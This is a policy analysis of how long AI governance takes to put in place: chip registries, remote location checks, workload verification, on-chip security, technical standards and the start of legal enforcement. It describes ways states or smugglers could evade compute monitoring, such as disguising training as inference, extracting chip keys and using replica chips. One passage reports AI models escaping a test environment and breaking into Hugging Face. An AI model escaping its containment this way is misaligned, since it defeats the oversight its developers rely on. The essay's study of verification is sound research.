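Inspectors can count chips as soon as a government lets them in. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they also install security cameras, so that nobody can remove declared chips unnoticed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds the option of stationing inspectors permanently at data centres and chip factories. But inspectors cannot tell whether chips are missing unless they know which serial numbers belong in the building, and the United States has no central registry of who owns the chips it exports.

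Matching serial numbers can also mislead inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and put non-working replicas in their place, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers attached. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the machines run.

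With a registry in place, an agency could recall chips at random instead of travelling to them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which leaves little time to bring it back from another country. It takes few recalls to expose smuggling on a large scale. If a share f of the registered chips has gone missing, the chance that n random recalls include at least one of them is

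1 − (1 − f)^n

With 5% missing, 60 recalls give a 95% chance. They would reveal nothing about chips that never entered the registry.

Signal delay makes it possible to check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have made a basic version work on Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own version. A smuggler could still cheat by extracting the key or taking over a server, and the method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse.

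The technology is nearly ready, but making it compulsory has been slow. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have safeguards against smuggling. A House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

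In November 2026 senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the bill became law in December 2026, the deadline would fall more than two and a half years after its introduction, for a check that engineers had already prototyped. The department could also choose "periodic" audits instead of location checks, but Rehman objects that owners who expected an audit could move their chips beforehand.

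### Checking what a data centre runs

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they are being used for. They could start quickly if they were allowed to read all of a company's code, and Scher and Thiergart stress that such access can often make up for missing technology. But the code and the model's weights, the numbers set during training, are among a company's or state's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see them might have to live on site with limited contact with their own country. Much of the research on verification aims to provide the same assurance without exposing the secrets, so most of the lead time comes from the need for confidentiality.

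Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These three need the least new technology. Frontier projects also have many potential informants. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. It is unclear how well these layers would work against a determined state, which could confine a violation to a few closely watched people. A violation would also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

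The other three layers are security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The owner would declare every large job. Inspectors would use the sensors to estimate how much computing took place, and would rerun random pieces of the declared jobs on machines that both sides trust. Any computing that the declared jobs don't explain would have to be too little for a violation.

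The difficulty is making the sensors precise enough. A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips running for 90 days would use 9 million chip-days. If the sensors are accurate to within 5%, up to 450,000 chip-days could go unexplained. That is enough to run 5,000 chips for the whole 90 days, which Baker and colleagues would count as large scale.

Owners can also disguise what they do. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity, while inference (running a finished model) uses 20%. A state could make training look like inference by running it at 20% of capacity, but it would take twice as long. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power and network use. Those tests were on cooperative systems, and nobody has systematically tested such software against deliberate disguise.

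Researchers began work on this in 2026. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew during training, inference, non-AI work, and training hidden inside declared inference. This is the right kind of test, but it covered only one model of chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains only a schematic design for a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world.

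A working device would still take time to test, approve and manufacture. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with development and pilots, then having the world's best security experts try to break the devices, and only then manufacturing them. These steps have to happen in sequence, so a delay in any of them would delay the whole process. Rival states would also have to approve the design jointly, because the data centre's owner would fear spying and the inspectors would fear tampering. Manufacturing could be a large job too. The most precise version might need a device for every chip, or millions in total, although one per server rack would be enough if the parties accepted larger errors.

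Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to three years for added devices therefore looks optimistic for an agreement between rivals. The reruns would need a data centre trusted by both sides, which Scher and Thiergart say could take years of joint work. Money could probably shorten the research more than any other part, because so few people have worked on it. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific problems on their list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main designs.

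### Building the checks into new chips

Functions inside the chip could give the most complete record, since they have direct access to its code and data. Many AI chips already have two of the features needed. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. In a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests in private. Under an agreement, chips could sign certificates of what they had computed, or stop working without a current licence.

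Chipmakers designed these features mainly to protect their customers' data, which is easier than convincing one state that another is not cheating with hardware in its own building. According to Baker and colleagues, people found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Software updates can fix some such faults, but not faults in the circuits. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Skipping the security tests to save a year could therefore cause a delay of several years if the chips turned out to be unsafe.

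The two published estimates for new chips differ mainly in how long they allow for replacing old ones. The longer one, which Ansari takes from Aarne and colleagues, allows 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop the chips and another four years for the chips to spread. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years for both stages. The low end of their range is hard to believe, because they allow at least two years just to develop and test an inference-only chip before mass production begins. Adding security to an existing design may be quicker, though.

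### Replacing the chip stock

How fast a new function spreads depends on how fast the world buys chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This describes new capacity, not the total in use. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, however, the total eventually grows at the same rate, so suppose that it also doubles every nine months. Suppose too that every new chip in the world carries the function from a certain date, that the function works, and that nobody scraps any old chips. After t months, the share of computing power without the function is

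uncovered share = 2^(−t/9)

The middle column of the table shows the result. The other columns relax one assumption each.

| Months after the first covered chips ship | 90% of new capacity covered | All new capacity covered | All covered, but total doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 55% | 50% | 71% |
| 18 | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| 36 | 16% | 6% | 25% |

If a tenth of new capacity never gets the function, the uncovered share can't fall below 10%. This could easily happen, since China's Huawei makes its own AI chips and might not adopt a function designed in the United States. Scrapping old chips would lower all the figures.

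A fall in the uncovered share can give a false sense of progress, because the uncovered amount stays the same. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports the total for January 2026, measuring each chip's capacity against that of Nvidia's H100. If the total reached 240 million by January 2029 and every chip sold in between carried the function, 6% would be uncovered. That 6% would be the original 15 million, or 150 times the capacity of Colossus 1, which Epoch AI lists as the largest data centre in September 2024.

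Whether this remainder matters depends on what the agreement limits. If it covers only the largest training runs at any given time, old chips matter less every year. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre doubles every seven months. If that continued, a single site would hold more than 15 million H100 equivalents by early 2029. But if the agreement bans models above a fixed level of ability, old chips become more of a problem over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level falls to about a third each year. At that rate, after three years, 15 million old chips could do what would have taken about 400 million at the start.

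On the same assumptions, every nine months of delay before the first covered chips ship also doubles the stock of chips that lack the function. Starting in January 2029 instead of January 2026 would leave 240 million H100 equivalents uncovered instead of 15 million. States would then have to inspect those chips, add devices to them or pay to replace them.

### Proposals for a chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The work would start with unique identifiers and a registry, then add custody records and random audits, and finally functions on the chip. Belfield expects that institutions like this may take years or decades to build. But a registry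 is useful on its own, and export controls are already a reason to build one.

The agreement would have leverage because so few companies make advanced chips. Many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three firms. Ansari warns that this concentration may end before the hardware is ready.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty centered on chip monitoring, gives another reason to act quickly. Monitoring would become harder the further AI advances before an agreement begins, because checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research.

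Rivals may still refuse. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An agreement that rationed chips made by the United States and its allies would invite the same objection.

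### The test-ban monitoring network

States can build verification long before a treaty is in force, as they did with the network that monitors nuclear tests. In 1976, 18 years before talks on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began, a group of scientific experts started meeting in Geneva to work out how states could pool seismic data. They organised large trials that began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. After states adopted the treaty in 1996, a preparatory commission began to build a global network of 337 stations and laboratories. The network was little more than half complete when it detected North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. About nine tenths of it now works, although the treaty has never entered into force.

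Even after 20 years of groundwork, it took another ten to build a useful but unfinished network. Few governments were in a hurry during those years, so the dates are a poor guide to how fast an urgent programme could move. The history is better evidence that governments will pay for verification while the treaty itself is stalled.

The comparison with AI fails in one respect, because a seismometer can detect an explosion in another country, while a power sensor has to sit inside the data centre it monitors. The closest equivalent in the test-ban treaty is its provision for on-site inspections, which states cannot use until the treaty is in force. Critics of nuclear analogies similarly argue that AI is digital and hard to detect. Hatz replies that it is useful to learn why a nuclear measure would fail for AI. Here, the lesson is that scientists can do the research and trials without a treaty,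 but access to other states' data centres still requires those states' consent.

### Building before the rules are known

One objection to starting early is that engineers may build equipment that checks the wrong thing. Suppose chipmakers add a counter that stops a chip after a fixed amount of training. Ansari lists several ways around limits on training, such as improving an existing model with a little extra training, transferring abilities from a larger model, or using more computing power when the model runs. If negotiators later decided to limit how companies use finished models, the counter would help little, and replacing it would take another generation of chips.

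Baker and colleagues reply that much of the work of verification is the same whatever the rule. To check compliance with a safety test, a limit on military models or a halt to development, inspectors first have to identify which models, data and code the chips used. They can then run whatever test the agreement requires. Registries, tamper-evident casings and jointly trusted computers would be useful under many rules.

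The reply is persuasive for rules about large-scale computing, but some of the methods would miss dangerous uses of a model that need only a few chips, and a rule about a company's cybersecurity would need other checks. A device that can check many rules is also more complicated and so harder to secure. Ansari quotes the designers of one such device, who admit that early versions may have to compromise on both security and the sophistication of the rules.

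Chipmakers could reduce the risk by building only the basics into the circuits, such as a secret key, secure boot and protection against tampering, and leaving the tests to software that the parties can revise. They would still have to choose those basics years before anyone knew the agreement's rules. Waiting for the rules would avoid that risk, but at the current pace the stock of chips without any such function would double every nine months while they waited.

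## How long do technical standards take?

Inspecting a chip or testing a model requires prior agreement on what to test and what counts as a pass. A technical standard is a written record of such an agreement. It defines terms, sets requirements and, ideally, describes a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but lawmakers rely on them heavily. A parliament can require AI systems to be accurate and secure, and leave engineers to work out what that means for a tool that sorts job applications.

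The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, with national members from 34 countries. Employers, not these bodies, pay the experts who draft the standards, and many of those employers are companies that will have to follow the standards.

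### Stages and ballots

ISO gives each project 18, 24 or 36 months, and says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Some of that time is fixed waiting periods.

| Stage at ISO | What happens | Usual voting or comment period |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | None |
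| Committee draft (optional) | Committee members comment | 8 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national members vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National members vote yes or no on the final text | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO edits and publishes the standard | None |

The waiting periods add up to 40 weeks, about a quarter of a three-year project. The total falls to 24 weeks if the committee skips the optional stage and the enquiry leads to no technical changes that need a second vote. CEN and CENELEC follow the same pattern, with a 12-week public enquiry and an 8-week formal vote.

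Some European standards go through further stages because they support a law. The European Commission requests such a "harmonised" standard and, once it is published, checks it against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an AI system developed in line with a cited standard is legally presumed to conform to the Act. A company may comply in some other way, but then has to show for itself that its system conforms.

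### Learning to measure

Most of the three years goes on drafting, arguing and answering comments, and how long that takes depends on how well people understand the subject. A committee can write a standard for a screw thread as soon as it agrees on the dimensions, because everyone already knows how to measure a millimetre. For a new property, somebody first has to define it, devise a test, and show that different laboratories get similar results. Measurement specialists split the variation in results into two parts:

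s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the spread in results when one laboratory repeats a test, s_L is the spread between laboratories, and s_R is the total. If s_L is large, a product may pass or fail depending on who tests it, which makes the test nearly useless to a regulator. The only way to measure s_L is to have several laboratories test the same thing, and changing the voting rules would not make that faster.

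In nanotechnology, regulators waited about six years between a definition and a practical way to apply it. In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in some dimension. No single method could count particles that small in every kind of material, so NanoDefine, an EU-funded research project, worked on suitable methods from 2013 to 2017. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) uses the project as a case study for AI, and one of its lessons is to settle definitions and measurements early.

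With AI, people often disagree about the definition too. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reporting AI risks and includes a sample report on a system that screens job applicants. The report uses two measures of fairness. One compares the share of qualified applicants that the system accepts from each group, and allows a difference of up to 0.05. The other compares the share of all applicants accepted from each group, and requires the lower rate to be at least 0.80 of the higher. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified and 30 of 100 from another, and that the system accepts exactly those 80 people. It passes on the first measure, with a difference of zero, but fails on the second, with a ratio of 30/50 = 0.60. More testing can't settle which measure a standard should use, because the choice depends on what people think fairness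 requires.

Committees can agree on a standard more quickly if it covers a company's procedures instead of its product. For example, a quality management standard can require a company to choose a fairness measure, test against it and keep records, without specifying which measure to use. But a company could follow such a standard and still sell a bad system.

### The European standards for high-risk AI

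The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. General-purpose models, including frontier models, come under separate rules.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC started early. They set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked them for standards on ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The deadline was 30 April 2025, fifteen months before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

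In September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays, and by April 2025 they said the work would extend into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) then replaced the original request and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025. That was only 69 days away, and the two bodies had already said the work would run past it. The decision remains in force until 28 February 2027, which may better indicate when the Commission expected the work to finish.

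The committee was large and inexperienced. More than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in its May 2025 meeting, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. Working groups keep the number of pairs who must coordinate far below the 44,850 that Brooks's formula gives for 300 people, but a Council of the European Union working paper lists both the search for consensus and the many newcomers to standards drafting among the difficulties.

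The law was also changing while the committee worked. In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which the committee might have used. But Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office judged in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the final Act. The Europeans therefore wrote their own standard.

AI's novelty was probably the hardest problem. The Commission wanted standards that reflected the "generally acknowledged state of the art" and, where applicable, contained objective criteria and test methods, but Smith points out that some of the requested topics had no state of the art to write down. He adds that harmonised standards have been late before, so AI's novelty can't explain the whole delay.

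### Emergency measures

In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards the Commission had requested. On 30 September they stopped registering new projects unrelated to the request until the public enquiry on those standards was over, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later they decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and to skip the formal vote on any draft that did well in the enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

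Skipping the vote saves about eight weeks, which is little in a process that had already run for more than two years. The small group could save more because fewer people would have to agree on each sentence, but people objected for the same reason. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) noted that several of those closely involved opposed the move, and the law firm CMS reported that committee members warned of serious unintended consequences. When the boards skip a vote, the committee addresses enquiry comments only in the next version, so a mistake that a reviewer has already spotted could still go into the published standard.

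The development of the standards also drew complaints about openness. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The first standard, on quality management, did go through a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months after the original deadline. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was nearly 41 months after the first request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything", which seems too strong for a standard about how companies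 organise their work. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) shows that the other standards were well behind in July.

| Standard | Position |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Computer vision | Enquiry complete by July 2026, with a new vote to follow |
| Risk management | Enquiry due to close on 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Enquiry due to close on 30 July 2026 |
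| Logging | Enquiry due to close on 20 August 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | Enquiry expected to open in September 2026 |
| Bias | Enquiry expected to open in September 2026 |

The list has no general standard for accuracy or robustness, although the Commission asked for both. The order in which the standards arrived fits the idea that measurement is what holds them up, since the first was about a company's procedures, and bias and data quality were among the last. But risk management was also late, and it is largely about procedures too, so the order is not a clean test of that idea.

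The standards on bias and data quality will probably miss the late 2026 target. A 12-week enquiry that opened in September would end in late November at the earliest, leaving a few weeks for the remaining steps.

### The Digital Omnibus

By late 2025 it was clear that the duties would begin before most of the standards existed. On 19 November, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act as part of a package to simplify EU digital rules. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the original plan tied the start date to the availability of the standards or substitutes for them. Companies would have had 6 or 12 months to comply, depending on the type of system, after the Commission confirmed that these were available, with fixed final dates in case it never did.

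The legislators kept those final dates and dropped the link. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these start dates for the main high-risk duties:

- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools
- 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product

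Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but the duties can no longer begin early if the standards are ready early. The regulation took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. Late standards were only one of the stated reasons for the delay. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, so the original date might have been missed even if the standards had been on time.

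The sixteen-month delay will leave more high-risk systems exempt from the new requirements after they take effect. A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the new date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

The new dates may still be too early for some standards. EN 18286 was adopted about eight months after its enquiry began and took legal effect three months later. At that pace, standards on bias and data quality that went out for enquiry in September 2026 would take effect around August 2027. Companies would then have less than four months before the December deadline, although the Commission's proposal would have given them six. Skipping the formal vote might recover some of that time. The Commission is also drafting guidelines to use if the standards are not ready, according to CADE's *Commission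 prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. That seems fair on standards, though the committee needed the time. The EU had made a legal duty depend on technical work whose length nobody could predict. It allowed a margin of fifteen months, and the first standard was late by about that much.

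### Quicker instruments

For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice, which took a little over nine months to draft. The AI Office held the first meeting on 30 September 2024 and published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the date set in the Act. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, more than attended the JTC 21 meeting, so having many participants does not by itself make drafting slow. The main difference was that independent experts chosen by the AI Office chaired the work, collected comments on successive drafts and settled the wording themselves. National members had no vote, and the text did not need companies' agreement, though each company could decide whether to sign it. Most of the leading developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

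The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A developer can rely on it to show compliance, but under the 2026 regulation such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It is less detailed too, and on safety it lets developers set many of their own risk thresholds, drawing on frameworks that some of them already had. The comparison somewhat favours the Code, since it applies to a few companies with large technical staffs, while the high-risk standards have to work for hospitals, banks and small software firms.

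The United States took about two years to produce a voluntary framework. A law of 1 January 2021 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write one within two years, and NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. NIST asked for information, held workshops and put out two drafts for comment. The framework groups its advice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and sets no minimum standard for any of them. NIST could finish nearly on time because it could leave out what nobody knew how to measure, much as the negotiators of the quick treaties left out what they could not agree on. Even without votes, national members or legal consequences, the work took two years, which suggests that much of the time in standards work goes on consultation and drafting.

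NIST has since tried to shorten the drafting. In a pilot that began in 2025, its staff collect views and write a "zero draft", which they give to a standards body as a starting text. The standards body then follows its normal procedure, so its members still vote and lose only some influence over the starting text. The first topics were the documentation of models and datasets, and methods of testing AI. A zero draft might save months of argument over structure and definitions, but it will save less time on testing, because someone still has to show that the tests work.

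### A shared schema in four to five years

Wasi and colleagues want developers to report a system's biases, energy use, data sources and limitations in a machine-readable file, which they compare to a nutrition label. Regulators in different countries could read the same file and apply their own thresholds. Wasi and colleagues hope the practice can spread through markets, without a treaty. In their timeline, large public buyers start to demand these files within one to two years, and the main cloud companies settle on one format after about three. Within four to five years, ISO and the IEC "may ratify the schema". The paper calls this an "upper-bound scenario", which seems to mean the most ambitious outcome, not the longest possible wait.

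The last stage is plausible. ISO and the IEC have fast procedures for approving existing specifications, and they would have one to two years to do so if companies already used a common format by the third year. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, is a close parallel because Wasi and colleagues model their proposal on such lists. Work on SPDX began in 2010, and it became an international standard in 2021. Developing the format and getting people to use it took about ten of those years, and the formal procedure took about one.

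That history and the paper's own comparisons make the earlier stages look optimistic. The EU's data protection law took six years from proposal to enforcement. ISO 27001, an information security standard, took about a decade after 2005 to become widespread, even though it grew out of a British standard first published in 1995. The timeline depends most on its first step, and if public buyers take four years to act instead of two, every later step will be delayed. Faveri and colleagues' roadmap for governments is similar in length, at 60 months, but it is also a plan rather than a record of how long anything took.

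Even if the estimate is right, it covers only a file format. The paper concedes that methods for assessing problems such as bias and the drift of AI agents are still "fragmented and underdeveloped", and that without better ones the label could become "compliance theater". It recommends funding research on evaluation but does not estimate how long that research would take. To keep the standard from going out of date, it proposes dividing the schema into modules that experts can update separately. This should work well for the format, since adding a field to a file is easy, but laboratories would still need to show that they get the same answer from each new test.

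## How long does a law take to reach enforcement?

Legislators can pass a law without waiting for a finished test, but passing it may be less than half the work. An agency may then have to write detailed rules before companies know exactly what to do. The lead time ends only when a regulator can enforce the law against a company that ignores it, and the best evidence of that is a first formal demand, inspection or fine.

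| Law | First text | Adopted | Duties begin | First text to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |

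### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Member states agreed on a common position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. The two sides reached a deal in December 2023 and gave final approval in May 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

The Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of the Act's rules for these models after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act", according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Those rules therefore became law in under two years. One advantage of already having a bill under negotiation is that legislators can apparently add a new subject to it quickly.

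The duties then began in stages. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, got its formal powers over them only on 2 August 2026, so for a year nobody could enforce the general-purpose model duties. The office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, five years and four months after the proposal.

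During that year, according to the European Commission, the AI Office was already receiving information from developers and holding technical discussions with them, and it still prefers to begin that way. But informal contact has limits. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). By mid-October Euronews was describing such incidents as the first real test of the new powers (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

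A fine could take much longer. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission proposed in December 2020. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under that law against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. If the AI Office also took two years from its first requests, it would issue the first fine for a general-purpose model in August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. A fine for a simple breach, such as refusing to hand over documents, might take less time.

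National authorities are further behind. They will enforce most of the high-risk rules, whose start the EU has postponed. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their single contact point was, although the deadline was August 2025.

### Why some laws were quick

California's SB 53 requires fairly little that companies were not already doing. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and they may not punish certain employees who raise concerns. As Winter and Bullock point out, most frontier developers were already publishing similar frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore needed no technical standard or long adjustment period. It also needed no new regulator, since the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the attorney general can sue.

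State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025 and added the main transparency duties in July. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the usual start date for new California laws.

The twelve months don't include an earlier attempt, though. Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice, which they published in June 2025. Counting from SB 1047, California took 23 months. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the state bills of 2025 emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. As with the Chernobyl conventions, later drafters could reuse material from a failed attempt and had a good idea of what to leave out.

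New York's RAISE Act shows that a law can be slow to take effect even when its duties are modest. Like California's SB 53, it centres on published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the Californian law. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53's. One likely reason is that New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, and that office needs time to hire staff. The delay may lead to better supervision.

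China was faster than either. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI services. It took comments for a month and issued the final text with six other agencies in July. The measures took effect on 15 August. By the end of August Baidu and several other companies had approval to open their chatbots to the public, so the regulator was using the measures less than five months after publishing the draft.

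The agencies acted under existing data and cybersecurity laws, so they didn't need a vote by the legislature. The regulator also had a registry of algorithms from 2022 that it could extend to chatbots. The comments still led to a weaker requirement on training data. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that the data was true and accurate, while the final version requires them to take effective steps to improve it. The final version also exempts research that companies do not offer to the public.

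The speed, however, left companies seeking approval for six months without knowing exactly what a pass required, because China's standards committee didn't publish detailed requirements for training data and testing until February 2024. A general AI law has moved more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plan in 2023 but had produced no bill two years later. The pace of the 2023 measures therefore seems to be due more to the kind of legal instrument than to the country.

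### How US agencies make rules

When the US Congress passes a law on a technical subject, it often leaves the details to a federal agency. The agency must usually follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a proposed rule, collects comments, answers the important ones and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. For significant rules, a White House office reviews both the proposal and the final version, and may take up to 90 days each time, or longer with an extension. Major rules must wait 60 days before taking effect. With a 60-day comment period, these steps add up to

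90 + 60 + 90 + 60 = 300 days

Agencies generally take years to issue a rule, because they have to gather evidence, draft the rule and answer comments in enough detail to survive a lawsuit. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) traced 16 rules from start to publication. They took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. GAO found in 2012 that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average.

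Sixteen rules chosen as case studies are a weak basis for a general figure, especially since workplace safety rulemaking is notoriously slow. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, studied a much larger set of rules and found little evidence that procedural requirements delay most of them. The two findings may be compatible if long delays mainly affect contested rules, and a rule restricting frontier AI would almost certainly be contested.

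Litigation can stop a finished rule. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on carbon emissions from existing power plants in June 2014 and finalized them in August 2015. The Supreme Court suspended them six months later, and they never took effect.

An agency can lawfully skip the proposal if it has "good cause", for example because delay would be dangerous, and it may collect comments afterwards. Rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt too. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal. Export controls are also exempt from the usual procedure, so the Commerce Department could announce its controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and have them all in force two weeks later.

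An agency can act even faster if an existing law gives it the necessary power. The research institute LawAI surveyed such powers in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* and ranked the Defense Production Act as the most useful. This Korean War law lets the president collect information from industry. President Biden used it in an executive order of 30 October 2023, and within three months the Commerce Department was requiring AI developers to submit reports.

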